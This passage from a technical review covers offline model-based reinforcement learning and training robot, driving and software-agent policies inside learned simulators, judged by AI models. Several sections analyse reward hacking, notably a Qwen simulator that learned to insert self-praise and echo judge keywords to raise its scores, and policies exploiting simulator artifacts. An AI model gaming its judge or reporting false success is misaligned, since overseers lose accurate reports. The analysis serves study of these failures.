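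More data doesn't always help, either. The hospital that gave a life-saving drug mostly to its sickest patients didn't record how sick they were. Five networks trained on 100,000 of its records would all predict that treated patients die more often. Treating and not treating are both common in the logs, so MOReL would classify both as known. MOPO would penalize both almost equally, since chance affects both outcomes and the networks' predictions agree for both. Either algorithm would then learn to withhold the drug from everyone.

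## Experiments that question the need for pessimism

According to the theory behind MOPO and MOReL, policies fail because of errors in the learned model. If so, a more accurate model should give better policies, and a perfect model should need no penalty. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the D4RL robots. These robots are simulated, so the researchers could replace the learned model with the program that governs them.

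### Training in a perfect model

Sims and colleagues took MOBILE, one of the strongest methods in MOPO's line, and changed only the model, replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones. MOBILE's average score over nine datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5. The walker did worst, falling from 97.6 to 7.6, while the cheetah lost only about eight points. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every penalty based on uncertainty becomes zero. Any method that adds such a penalty to the same training procedure, including MOPO, therefore becomes the same algorithm and fails in the same way.

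The failure comes from stopping rollouts early. These methods train on rollouts of a few steps and rely on Q-values to account for everything that happens later. Training updates the Q-values by the rule

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

which moves the estimate for a state $s$ and action $a$ towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state $s'$. The rule works if training also updates the estimate at $s'$ at some point. But the last state of a rollout appears only as $s'$, and some states are so far from the logs that no policy can get to them before the last step. Sims and colleagues call these states edge-of-reach. Training keeps using their values and never corrects them.

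Suppose a robot earns at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so no state can be worth more than 100. If the network wrongly values an edge-of-reach state at 300, the step before it gets a value of 1 + 0.99 × 300 = 298, and the policy learns to move toward that state. Neural networks give similar values to similar states, so raising the estimate next to the edge tends to raise the estimate at the edge too, and both estimates keep climbing.

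When the researchers trained the walker in a learned model without a penalty, its Q-values passed ten billion. The model's predicted rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true rewards. For overoptimistic predictions to produce such Q-values, they would have had to be about a hundred million per step.

A smaller experiment tested the explanation directly. A point moved around a plane under known rules. The task lasted 30 steps, but training used rollouts of 10. Performance improved at first, then collapsed as the policy learned to head for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

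Their practical fix, RAVL, trains several Q-networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The estimates are mostly similar for states that training has updated but vary for edge-of-reach states, so the lowest estimate there is low and the policy no longer favors those states. RAVL averaged 96.0 with the true dynamics and 93.8 with learned models. It still uses pessimism, but applies it to the values rather than the model.

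Sims and colleagues think that earlier penalties worked largely by accident. A model is most uncertain far from the logged data, which is also where edge-of-reach states tend to be. In three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's Q-networks was between 0.27 and 0.49. These correlations are modest, so the penalties may well have had other effects too. The researchers also acknowledge that learned models of the D4RL robots are very accurate over short rollouts, which leaves few model errors to exploit. On a harder benchmark where the policy receives only camera images of the robot, they kept an uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

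This particular failure does not necessarily affect problems with few steps. A simulated course of inclisiran has about eleven injections, so a rollout can cover all of them without ending on an unchecked value.

### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, from December 2025, applies the same idea to robots by lengthening the rollouts. After $H$ simulated steps, the estimated value of the starting point is

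$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{j+1} + \gamma^H Q(\hat s_H, \hat a_H)$$

The first part adds up predicted rewards, and the second is the Q-value where the rollout stops. With a discount factor of 0.99, that final Q-value keeps 95 percent of its weight after five steps but less than 1 percent after 500.

The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, omits the uncertainty penalty on Bayesian grounds. Many different models fit the logs, so the policy should do well on average across them rather than in the worst case. The policy also uses what has happened so far to infer, during use, which model is closest to the truth.

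An example from the NEUBAY paper illustrates this. An agent must choose between two slot machines, and the logs cover only machine A, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty will play A forever. NEUBAY's agent trains on many guesses about how often machine B pays out, some high and some low, and learns to try B briefly before settling on one machine. Suppose it plays 100 times, trying B five times and then always picking the better machine. It wins about 90 times if B pays out 90 percent of the time and about 48 times if B pays out 10 percent of the time, compared with about 50 for an agent that always plays A.

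Trying an option with no track record is a good bet with slot machines, but with heart patients it means giving people an unproven treatment. The agent also benefits from the attempt only if the result arrives while it can still change its decisions, and a heart attack four years later comes too late. The paper itself suggests restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

Long rollouts also let prediction errors grow, which short ones were meant to prevent. NEUBAY therefore trains 100 networks and ends a rollout when their predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the logs, rather than after a fixed number of steps. Each rollout uses one network throughout, whereas MOPO draws a new one at every step. The networks also use layer normalization, which rescales their internal signals and so limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predicted states in a cheetah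 test diverged after about ten steps. With these measures, the longest rollouts ran for at least 256 steps on 21 of the 23 tasks that allow 1,000 steps.

Stopping rollouts earlier made NEUBAY's results much worse. Lowering the uncertainty threshold so that the most uncertain 1 percent of logged state-action pairs would also end a rollout cut its average score on the twelve D4RL robot datasets from 80.1 to 45.1. At 10 percent, the average fell to 22.5. In the failed runs, the Q-values were far above the policy's actual performance, as Sims and colleagues' explanation predicts. NEUBAY is still somewhat cautious because, like MOReL, it stops rollouts at the edge of the data. But MOReL penalizes the policy for getting there, while NEUBAY uses the Q-value at that point.

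NEUBAY set the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, though only three of those gains were statistically significant. Its results depended on the logs:

- On 11 datasets with low-quality logs, it was among the best methods on 5.
- On 7 datasets with logs of medium quality and moderate variety, it was among the best on 5.
- On 15 datasets with logs of medium quality but little variety, it was among the best on only 3.

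It scored 106.4 on the walker's medium logs, where the previous best was 95.5, but only 54.2 on the hopper's medium logs, where the best rival scored 110.8. In mazes for a four-legged robot, it averaged 28.8, while the best method with a learned model averaged 64.9.

Adding a light penalty back into NEUBAY left the D4RL average almost unchanged at 80.4, and the heaviest penalty reduced it to 57.4. But on the hopper's medium logs, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

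### Pessimism inside the model

Other 2026 work keeps the pessimism but builds it into the learned model. In adversarial model learning, the policy and the model play against each other:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\hat T \in \mathcal{M}}\; V^{\pi}_{\hat T}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models that stay close to the best fit to the logs, and $V^{\pi}_{\hat T}$ is the policy's value in model $\hat T$. The policy is trained to maximize this value and the model to minimize it. RAMBO, the best-known version, gives the adversarial part of the model's training a weight of only 0.0003. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* explains why the weight is so small by showing that Q-values on one cheetah dataset fell far below zero at weights of 0.05 and 0.1, and that training collapsed at 0.1.

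That paper's replacement, ROMI, finds the lowest estimated value among states within a distance $\xi$ of each recorded next state, and trains the model to predict a next state with about that value. For example, if a hopper landed upright but a slightly tilted landing would be worth less, the model learns to predict a state about as bad as the tilted landing. A model trained only to match values could predict physically wrong states, so ROMI also trains it on the recorded transitions, with a second network setting the weight of each one. On the same cheetah dataset, training stayed stable for every $\xi$ tested from 0.01 to 10, and a larger $\xi$ gave lower Q-values, so the user can control how cautious the method is.

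Lin and colleagues' method falls between the two approaches. It also treats the true model as unknown and averages over several candidates, but it draws ten models from its pool and keeps only the five that predict the lowest values for each action.

The next table compares the three methods on the twelve D4RL robot datasets, with each row averaging over the hopper, walker and cheetah.

| Logs | NEUBAY, no penalty | ROMI, pessimistic model | Lin and colleagues, weighted models |
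|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.9 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| Medium | 79.7 | 91.6 | 93.1 |
| Medium-replay | 94.0 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Medium-expert | 115.0 | 109.4 | 112.8 |
| All | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.7 |

Overall the methods are nearly tied. NEUBAY leads on three of the four kinds of logs and trails on the fourth only because of its hopper results. Its results vary a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points on the walker's medium logs. Someone who can deploy only one policy might reasonably prefer a method with a slightly lower average and more consistent results.

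The two sides disagree most clearly about low-quality data. Lin and colleagues conclude that more pessimism is needed there, but in the NEUBAY experiments, heavy penalties significantly worsened performance on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. Lin and colleagues' evidence is thin. When they made their method more pessimistic on random logs, the cheetah's score rose by 3 percent, the hopper's barely changed and the walker's fell by 5 percent. Their medium-expert results favor less pessimism. The hopper scored 119.9 when they had five models and used all of them, and 112.6 when they used only the five least favorable of twelve. The other two robots also scored higher with less pessimism.

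The papers also disagree about the purpose of pessimism. The ROMI paper calls it necessary to stop the policy from exploiting model errors, but its benchmark scores cannot establish that. ROMI also trains on short rollouts, and a model that predicts low-value states would hold down the unchecked Q-values at the end of a rollout even if the model's errors were harmless. Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics, as Sims and colleagues did, can separate these explanations.

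### Settings chosen by real trials

A penalty would nearly double NEUBAY's score on the hopper's medium logs, but the best penalty strength differs between datasets, and the researchers found it by running the resulting policies on the true robot. They chose two other settings for each dataset in the same way and reported the best results, which they describe as common practice. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) likewise finds that most papers on offline learning report results for the best settings without addressing how to choose them. Lin and colleagues avoid some of this problem by using the same main settings for every dataset, although settings that suit three walking robots may not suit other tasks.

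In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) measured how much methods depend on real trials. For each method, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original papers. They then repeatedly took eight of these policies and had a simple selection program try them, one episode at a time. After each trial, they recorded the true average performance of whichever policy looked best so far. The usual published score corresponds to an unlimited number of trials.

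On the datasets without walking robots, such as mazes and a robot hand turning a pen, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth out of ten methods. They did not beat plain imitation of the logs, no matter how many trials they were given. Jackson and colleagues attribute this partly to settings that earlier researchers had fitted too closely to walking robots.

A few trials can also mislead. Some policies trained on the hopper's medium logs were mediocre on average but had occasional excellent episodes, so at first, adding trials made the selection program more likely to choose one of them.

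Jackson and colleagues point out another way real-world knowledge gets into these experiments. Many methods with learned models, including MOPO, use the true rule for when an episode ends, such as when the robot falls. To build a comparable heart simulator, researchers would have to know in advance exactly which bodily states are fatal.

### Tuning from the logs alone

Researchers can instead estimate each policy's performance from the logs and choose the settings that look best. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that this could pick a policy close to the best available, provided the learning algorithm and the estimation method were chosen carefully. But *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the more practical estimators have settings of their own, such as a neural network's design.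 Standard reweighting of the logged data needs fewer choices, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon. In *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (2022), Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues tune an agent inside a model fitted to the logs, but the agent then keeps learning in the real world.

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) compared tuning from logs with tuning by real trials. Its method, TOReL, first fits several models to the logs. It adjusts the models' settings so that their prediction error and their disagreement are both small and about equal. An error much larger than the disagreement would mean the models are confidently wrong. TOReL then trains a policy with each candidate setting, runs it in the models, and picks the setting with the highest median return.

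The researchers applied this to 28 tuning problems, including some for MOPO and MOReL. In 18 of them, the predicted returns had a strong and statistically significant correlation with real performance. A user with only logs could not calculate the correlation to find out whether their own problem was like these 18.

Using ReBRAC, a method that learns without a model, they also measured how many real steps a selection program like Jackson and colleagues' would need to match TOReL's choice. The program needed 16,000 steps for the cheetah and 36,000 for the hopper, and it did not match TOReL on the walker within the budget. On these tasks, TOReL therefore did at least as well as a modest number of real trials. A hopper episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 36,000 steps means at least 36 episodes. If each episode took five years and they ran one after another, the tuning would take at least 180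 years.

TOReL's theoretical guarantee depends on the model's error in situations that a new policy would encounter, but in practice TOReL measures the error on the logs. This gap matters for new treatments. Disagreement between models may show that a policy has gone too far from the data, unless all the models are wrong in the same way.

Fellows and colleagues also built SOReL, a method meant to predict a policy's actual return before anyone uses it. Its average error was 120 for the cheetah and 70 for the hopper, against 470 and 550 for a standard estimator. The cheetah average includes only datasets large enough for the models' error and disagreement to match. With smaller datasets they did not match, which correctly indicated that the prediction was unreliable. The researchers had collected these logs to cover a wide range of behavior, but a hospital cannot get such variety by giving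 patients treatments at random.

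## Driving, robot arms and software agents trained inside learned simulators

The D4RL robots exist only in software, so a good score there doesn't show that a policy trained in a learned simulator will work on a physical machine or a live computer system. comma.ai has since tested such policies on real cars, researchers at New York University on a real robot arm, and Alibaba's Qwen team on live software. All three could check their policies because the real outcomes arrive within seconds or hours. comma.ai trains its policy to copy a teacher. The other two train theirs to raise a score that usually comes from another AI model, so a policy can exploit that model's mistakes as well as the simulator's.

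### comma.ai's driving policy

comma.ai sells a device that steers, brakes and accelerates an ordinary car while the driver supervises. Its software, openpilot, had about 20,000 users in 2025, and their drives supply the records.

A policy that only copies these drives tends to drift. People seldom end up half a metre off course, so the recordings rarely show how to get back, and each small error takes the policy further from anything in its training data. It has to practise recovering from its own mistakes, which is expensive and impractical on real roads. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators for this practice.

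comma.ai's older simulator, which it calls reprojective, estimates how far away everything in a recorded frame is, then uses geometry to redraw the scene from a position the car never occupied. The shift in viewpoint is exact, but the rest of the scene doesn't react. If the simulated car swerves towards another car, that car drives on as recorded. The simulator also has to guess at surfaces the original frame did not show, and it handles reflections and night lighting badly. To limit these faults, comma.ai usually kept the simulated car within four metres of the recorded one. That is enough to practise returning to the middle of the lane, but a car that brakes harder than the recorded one soon falls much further behind.

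In the newer, learned simulator, one network compresses each camera frame into a small array of numbers, and another predicts the next array from the past frames and the commanded movement. According to comma.ai's release notes, *openpilot 0.11* (2026), the predicting network has two billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes (nearly five years) of driving video. It takes two seconds of past video as input and generates up to seven seconds more, at a little over twice real-time speed on one graphics processor.

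A video model like this can produce plausible traffic even when the command has little effect on its output. comma.ai counters this with guidance, a technique that exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the command. A separate network estimates from the generated images how far the simulated car moved, and guidance brought this estimate much closer to the commanded movement.

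The learned simulator also acts as the teacher. Besides the past, it receives one second of real footage from later in the same drive, which gives it information about where the human driver ended up. When the simulated car is half a metre off course, the simulator generates images and a plan that lead back to that recorded future. A much smaller driving network, which sees only the past, learns to output the teacher's actions. The rollouts use a recent version of this network and add errors such as steering noise and delay, so the network practises in situations that its own mistakes create. The policy cannot learn to inflate a reward, because training does not use one.

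Showing the simulator the future can make its predictions unrealistic. In one of Goff and colleagues' clips, a simulated traffic light turns green to fit the later footage, though real traffic lights don't depend on where a car will be in a few seconds. The simulator predicts what the road looked like around a driver who reached the later position, which differs from what would happen if the car continued its error. This hardly matters for correcting a half-metre error, but it would matter a great deal for testing whether a policy crashes.

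comma.ai brought the learned simulator into its product in stages. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), it supplied the teacher's plans while the images still came from reprojection. Version 0.11, released on 17 March 2026 according to *comma.ai openpilot*, takes both from the learned simulator. The company believes this is the first robot policy shipped to the public after training entirely in a learned simulation. One small change had to come first. As *openpilot 0.10.3* explains, practice runs used to start with the car already off course, and they now start on course and add the disturbance gradually. The learned simulator probably needs this because each run continues from real frames, in which the car was where the driver had put it.

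The main gain was in speed control. Earlier versions did not reliably reach a sensible speed on the highway, because the geometric simulator could not simulate large changes of speed. The new policy did better in a simulated test on an empty highway. The evidence from real roads is that users of the test version now prefer letting the network control the speed to using openpilot's ordinary cruise control. These users are probably enthusiasts, though, and their preference does not show that the mode is safe. The release notes contain no figures on collisions or on how often drivers had to take over.

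The exploitation that comma.ai reports came from the geometric simulator. Its image faults and the correct action both depend on how far the simulated car is from the recorded one. If smears appear whenever the car is too far left, a policy can learn to steer right when it sees smears, without looking at the lane. That policy will match the teacher in the simulator but fail in a real car, where there are no smears. To counter this, comma.ai uses a bottleneck, which limits how much information passes from the vision network to the part that chooses actions. The network should then keep the information needed for driving and drop the smears. According to the release notes, the risk of cheating still limited how much the company could improve the policy, even with the bottleneck.

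comma.ai expects learned simulators to end this, on the grounds that a policy smaller than its simulator "won't cheat". That seems too strong. A small policy may be unable to learn everything about a large simulator, but a shortcut can be very simple, and responding to a smear takes few parameters. The company shows that image quality improves with more data and a larger model. This means that the faults are shrinking on average, but a faint blur would still be a usable cue if it appeared only when the car was off course.

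### World-Gymnast: a video model and a judge

The size rule would not protect *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), because its policy has seven billion parameters and its simulator has about 600 million.

The simulator is a video model called WorldGym, trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of recordings from many kinds of robot. Given a single photograph and a sequence of arm movements, it generates the camera images that should follow, each based on the 20 most recent frames. The policy turns a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers started with a general robot policy and trained it to imitate human demonstrations on one type of arm.

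Reinforcement learning came next, entirely inside the video model. For each photograph and instruction, the policy makes eight attempts of up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, looks at every third frame of each attempt and answers 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it did not. The training algorithm compares each answer $r_k$ with the group's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

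$$\hat A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Actions from attempts with a positive $\hat A_k$ become more likely, and the rest become less likely. If two of the eight attempts succeed, $\hat A_k$ is 1.6 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the algorithm discards the group because there is nothing to compare.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the policies on real arms, running 50 trials per task at AutoEval, a public facility that automates such trials. The table gives success rates with standard errors.

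| Task | Imitation | Imitation plus simulated successes | Hand-built simulator | World-Gymnast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 ± 10% | 30 ± 10% | 34 ± 7% | 58 ± 4% |
| Close the drawer | 62 ± 6% | 60 ± 8% | 74 ± 5% | 62 ± 6% |
| Eggplant into blue sink | 4 ± 4% | 10 ± 3% | 32 ± 10% | 72 ± 10% |
| Eggplant into yellow basket | 8 ± 4% | 17 ± 17% | 40 ± 10% | 78 ± 2% |

World-Gymnast's headline 18-fold improvement over imitation is the blue sink result, where successes rose from about 2 in 50 to 36. The ratio is so large because the starting policy almost never succeeded, but the gain is real. The policy in the second column of results had access to the same video model but only imitated the simulated attempts that an AI judge had approved, and it barely improved. The simulated data alone therefore doesn't explain World-Gymnast's advantage, and trial and error seems to have mattered.

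The comparison with the hand-built simulator, SIMPLER, is harder to interpret. SIMPLER included replicas of all four test scenes, while World-Gymnast trained on 17 other tasks, some of them similar, such as putting an eggplant into a pot. World-Gymnast still did better in three of the four scenes. The rewards also differed. On most tasks in SIMPLER, the starting policy succeeded too rarely to learn from a yes-or-no reward, so the researchers gave partial credit at every step: 0.1 for each of five conditions, such as grasping or lifting the object, and 1 for success. On that scale, holding an object in the air for two steps could earn as much as finishing the task. The policy trained in SIMPLER may have done worse because of the simulator's physics, its images, its reward or its smaller set of tasks, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

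Sharma and colleagues then saved about 100 real attempts per task, retrained the video model on them and trained the policy again, as in Sutton's Dyna. This raised success at closing the drawer to 95 percent. Training from only a photograph of the test scene raised it to 100 percent, but generally made the policy worse at other tasks. The paper also reports that adding distracting objects or new instructions to the training raised success from 74 percent to between 78 and 81 percent. Those figures come from the video model and an AI judge, so they could partly reflect the policy exploiting errors in either one.

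The judge gives a policy another way to score well without doing the task. The video model may show an eggplant landing in the sink when a real gripper would have dropped it, or the video may show a failure that GPT-4o calls a success. Suppose that a policy truly succeeds with probability $p$, and that the judge wrongly passes a share $f$ of failures and wrongly fails a share $m$ of successes. The average reward is

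$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f = f + (1-f-m)\,p$$

If $f$ and $m$ are fixed and add up to less than 1, the only way to raise the reward is to raise $p$. Such a judge slows learning but doesn't misdirect it. If $f$ depends on what the robot does, however, the judge can misdirect learning. For example, if GPT-4o tends to pass attempts in which the gripper hides the object, the policy can raise its reward by hiding the object.

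*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a basic reinforcement learning method. Random reward errors that average zero leave the expected update unchanged, and their effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. A bias that varies with the policy's behavior adds an error that more rollouts do not reduce.

Discarding groups with identical answers makes the judge's mistakes matter more on hard tasks. Suppose the policy always fails and the judge wrongly passes 5 percent of failures. About a third of the groups will contain at least one false success, and the algorithm keeps only those groups. A single false success in a group of eight gets an $\hat A_k$ of 2.5, while two real successes in such a group get 1.6 each. GPT-4o's instructions also warn that the video may contain artifacts. This should keep the judge from failing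 a good attempt because of blur, but it might also lead the judge to pass an attempt in which the eggplant jumps into the sink.

Sharma and colleagues warn that policies may exploit hallucinated physics, but they don't document specific cases. They list the judge's hallucinations as a limitation and leave preventing reward hacking to future work. The real-robot results show that the policies mostly learned genuine skills, at least on three of the tasks.

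### Qwen-AgentWorld: a language model in place of a computer

Software agents also need somewhere to practise, because an agent that sends emails or edits databases can do damage while it learns, and many company systems have no public copy. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to simulate the computer by predicting what it would display, given the session history and the agent's next command.

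The records contain more than ten million sequences of actions and responses from the team's test machines, public logs and earlier agent training. They cover seven settings: command-line terminals, programming projects, web search, web browsing, Android phones, desktop operating systems, and outside tools that agents call through a common protocol. Screens are represented as text descriptions of their buttons and fields, so the simulator never handles images.

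Predicting a response can take several steps of reasoning. In one example, the agent asks a local web server for data and passes the reply to a program that formats it. The simulator has to work out that the server's software is missing, so the server never started, the request returned nothing, and the formatting program will complain about empty input. It learns to do this in three stages:

1. Continued pre-training. An existing language model learns to predict the recorded responses, along with documents on subjects such as law and medicine. Many responses merely repeat the request, so only 5 percent of the text in the most repetitive ones counts towards training.
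2. Supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to reason in writing before it predicts. A general-purpose model writes three attempts at each example and a judge picks the best, which leaves 7,094 examples.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model predicts one response in each of about 92,000 recorded sessions and receives a score. A language model judge rates the format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality of some responses, and a program checks others as simply right or wrong. The team weights the two kinds of reward nine to one.

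The team also removed recorded steps in which the screen didn't change, usually because the machine was slow. Such steps would train the simulator to repeat the previous screen whatever the agent did. A model of a patient would have the same defect if its predictions didn't depend on the treatment.

The larger of the two simulators scored 58.7 out of 100 on 2,170 real responses from sources kept out of training. The same base model without this training scored 54.7, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. Every model did worst on web search, where the best score was 37.8, because a model can't infer the current contents of the web from a search query. The simulator's responses also become less faithful without a detailed description of the computer's starting state. A follow-up, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), adds a separate component to track the state and tests it on the same benchmark.

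The Qwen Team trained agents in the simulator by reinforcement learning and tested them on separate benchmarks to see whether the simulator was good enough for practice. The agents in this table are versions of a 35-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Practice environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval, everyday digital tasks | General model as simulator | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Claw-Eval | Qwen-AgentWorld | 65.4 | 69.7 |
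| Tool Decathlon, tool use | Qwen-AgentWorld, no special instructions | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Tool Decathlon | Qwen-AgentWorld, with instructions | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark, tool use | Qwen-AgentWorld, no special instructions | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| MCPMark | Qwen-AgentWorld, with instructions | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| WideSearch, web research | Live search engine | 34.0 | 45.6 |
| WideSearch | Qwen-AgentWorld, with instructions | 34.0 | 50.3 |

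For the tool-use tasks, the special instructions were essential. They direct the simulator to produce errors, withhold intermediate results or return long answers in pieces. The simulator also receives a summary of the hidden state, such as the database's contents, taken from real sessions in which an agent solved the task. The team credits the gain to both harder practice and a better-informed simulator, but the published comparison doesn't separate their effects.

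The claim that simulated practice can work better than real practice is based on the WideSearch rows. For this test, the team invented a thousand small worlds, such as the smartphone market of 2029, each built on a database of 300 to 500 made-up facts. An agent can't answer questions about them from memory, so it has to search. The team instructed the simulator to "tease information without fully answering", so the agent had to open the full pages. By the end of training, this agent opened about 4 pages per task, up from 2.5. The agent trained with the live search engine went down to 1.5, because the previews in real search results often contained enough information.

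WideSearch tasks require complete tables of facts, so the benchmark rewards agents that open more pages. The simulated search engine was less realistic than the live one, but training with it produced better results on this benchmark. Shortening the live search engine's previews could probably have a similar effect, but the team did not report such a test. The two agents must also have trained on different questions, since a live search engine has no pages about invented facts. The comparison covers one benchmark and the first 60 training steps, and the live-search agent might have caught up later. The simulated approach also still depended on real data, because the simulator was trained on real search sessions.

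Another result in the same paper suggests that the live-search score is a low bar. Training nearly the same starting model only to predict what computers display, with no practice as an agent, raised its WideSearch score from 33.4 to 46.2. That is slightly above the score of the agent that had practised on the live search engine. The simulated-practice experiment shows that practice in an invented world can produce large gains on real searches, but not that it is better than real practice of equal difficulty.

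The clearest exploitation in this project occurred in training the simulator rather than the agent. The judge gave higher scores to responses that contained self-praise, so the simulator began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. An agent that practised in such a simulator could learn that its commands work when they don't. In response, the team relied on the program that checks answers as right or wrong, which praise can't influence. Where only one output is correct, new instructions told the judge to require an exact match, so praise no longer raises the score. The team also added a filter that passes the judge only the predicted display, without the simulator's reasoning.

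The Qwen Team also tried a reward based on whether a judge thought a response could have come from a real computer, but training barely made progress. When the simulator's output was nearly identical to the real computer's, the judge had no basis for choosing, so the best predictions received almost random scores.

The agents could in principle have exploited the simulator too. The team argues that tests in real environments eliminate this concern, but the tests only show that at least some of the gain was real. An agent can improve overall and still pick up some habits that help only in the simulator. Opening four pages when one or two would be enough is arguably such a habit, though it was useful on WideSearch.

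### Dividing data between dynamics and rewards

Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, learns its reward from recorded play rather than from an outside judge. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used it to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its predecessor, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), needed 100 million steps of actual play. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict video, then learns to predict the recorded players' actions and rewards, and finally improves its policy inside its own predictions. The video predictor is given the actions but not the task, because otherwise it might predict a diamond whatever the agent does. During the last phase, a penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded players' behavior, which limits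 how much it can exploit errors in the predictions.

An agent like this has two things to learn, how the world changes (its dynamics) and what counts as success, and each needs its own data. Timor and colleagues work out how to divide a budget between them. They start from a relative of the simulation lemma in which the next state is certain and errors are distances between states:

$$|J - \hat J| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\,\bigl(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\bigr)}\;\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

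$J$ and $\hat J$ are the policy's total discounted rewards in the world and in the model, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are the largest errors in the predicted reward and the predicted next state. $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ are the most that the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change by one unit. The formula holds only if $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1, so that small differences shrink over time. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $L_\pi$ is 0.5, $L_f$ has to be below 0.67. Picking up an eggplant is unlikely to meet this condition, because a slightly different grip can decide whether it falls.

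The next step is to assume that each error shrinks as a power of the number of samples, $N^{-\alpha}$ for dynamics and $N^{-\beta}$ for rewards. The bound is then smallest when

$$\frac{\text{spending on dynamics}}{\text{spending on rewards}} = \frac{\alpha \times \text{dynamics term of the bound}}{\beta \times \text{reward term of the bound}}$$

This is a rearrangement of their rule. It balances the two purchases so that an extra dollar reduces the bound equally either way.

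In a small artificial environment, Timor and colleagues measured $\alpha$ as 0.11 and $\beta$ as 0.96. With these exponents, halving the reward error takes about twice as much data, while halving the dynamics error takes about 550 times as much. If the two terms of the bound are equal, the rule puts about 90 percent of the money into rewards, because the reward error falls faster with more data. As the budget grows, the reward error soon becomes small, and most of the money shifts to dynamics. A hundredfold increase in dynamics samples should be matched by only about a fourteenfold increase in reward samples.

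Only the direction of this advice is safe to use. The environment was a pair of randomly generated networks, and the exponents will differ elsewhere. The bound was typically 29 times too large in one set of tests and 286 times too large in another. Predictions of the best ratio of samples based on the bound's worst-case sensitivities were typically about 2,000 times too high. Using the sensitivities of the actual value function instead gave accurate ratios, but measuring those may be impractical for a large system.

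Timor and colleagues also ask whether to buy a few careful reward labels or many careless ones. Careful labels are better if doubling the price of a label more than halves the variance of its errors, and cheap ones are better if it reduces the variance by less than half. This rule applies only to errors that average out over many labels. A policy trained on blood tests of lipoprotein(a) as cheap labels would have learned to prescribe pelacarsen, and more patients would only have made it more confident.

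## Scoring robot policies in video simulators

A laboratory that has already trained several robot policies may only want to know which one works best. This requires less of a simulator than training a policy does. Real tests need a robot for every attempt and often a person to put the objects back. *GigaWorld-1* (GigaWorld Team, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls such testing a critical bottleneck for general-purpose robot policies. With a reliable video simulator, the laboratory could compare its policies without running any of them on the robot.

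### From one photograph to a success rate

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, describe the first version of WorldGym, the video model in which World-Gymnast later trained. The procedure for scoring a policy is short:

1. Take an image of the starting scene, from a real camera if the robot is real, and give it to the policy with a written instruction, such as to put the eggplant into the pot.
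2. Pass the policy's chosen arm movements to the video model, which generates the camera images that should follow.
3. Show those images to the policy, let it choose its next movements, and continue until the time allowed for the task runs out.
4. Ask a judge whether the robot completed the task. The judge can be a person or a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. WorldGym used GPT-4o, as World-Gymnast did later.
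5. Repeat from other starting images and report the share of successes.

The video model and the judge, GPT-4o, can both be wrong, so Quevedo and colleagues tested the judge separately on recordings with known outcomes. It correctly labelled 95 percent of the successes in LIBERO, a hand-built robot simulator, and 81 percent of those on a real robot, and it rarely labelled a failure as a success.

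The researchers then tested the whole procedure, using LIBERO in place of the real world. The video model's training data included LIBERO recordings of OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot policy. They scored OpenVLA on four groups of tasks, then added random noise to its movements and scored it again.

| Policy | Tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
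| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% |
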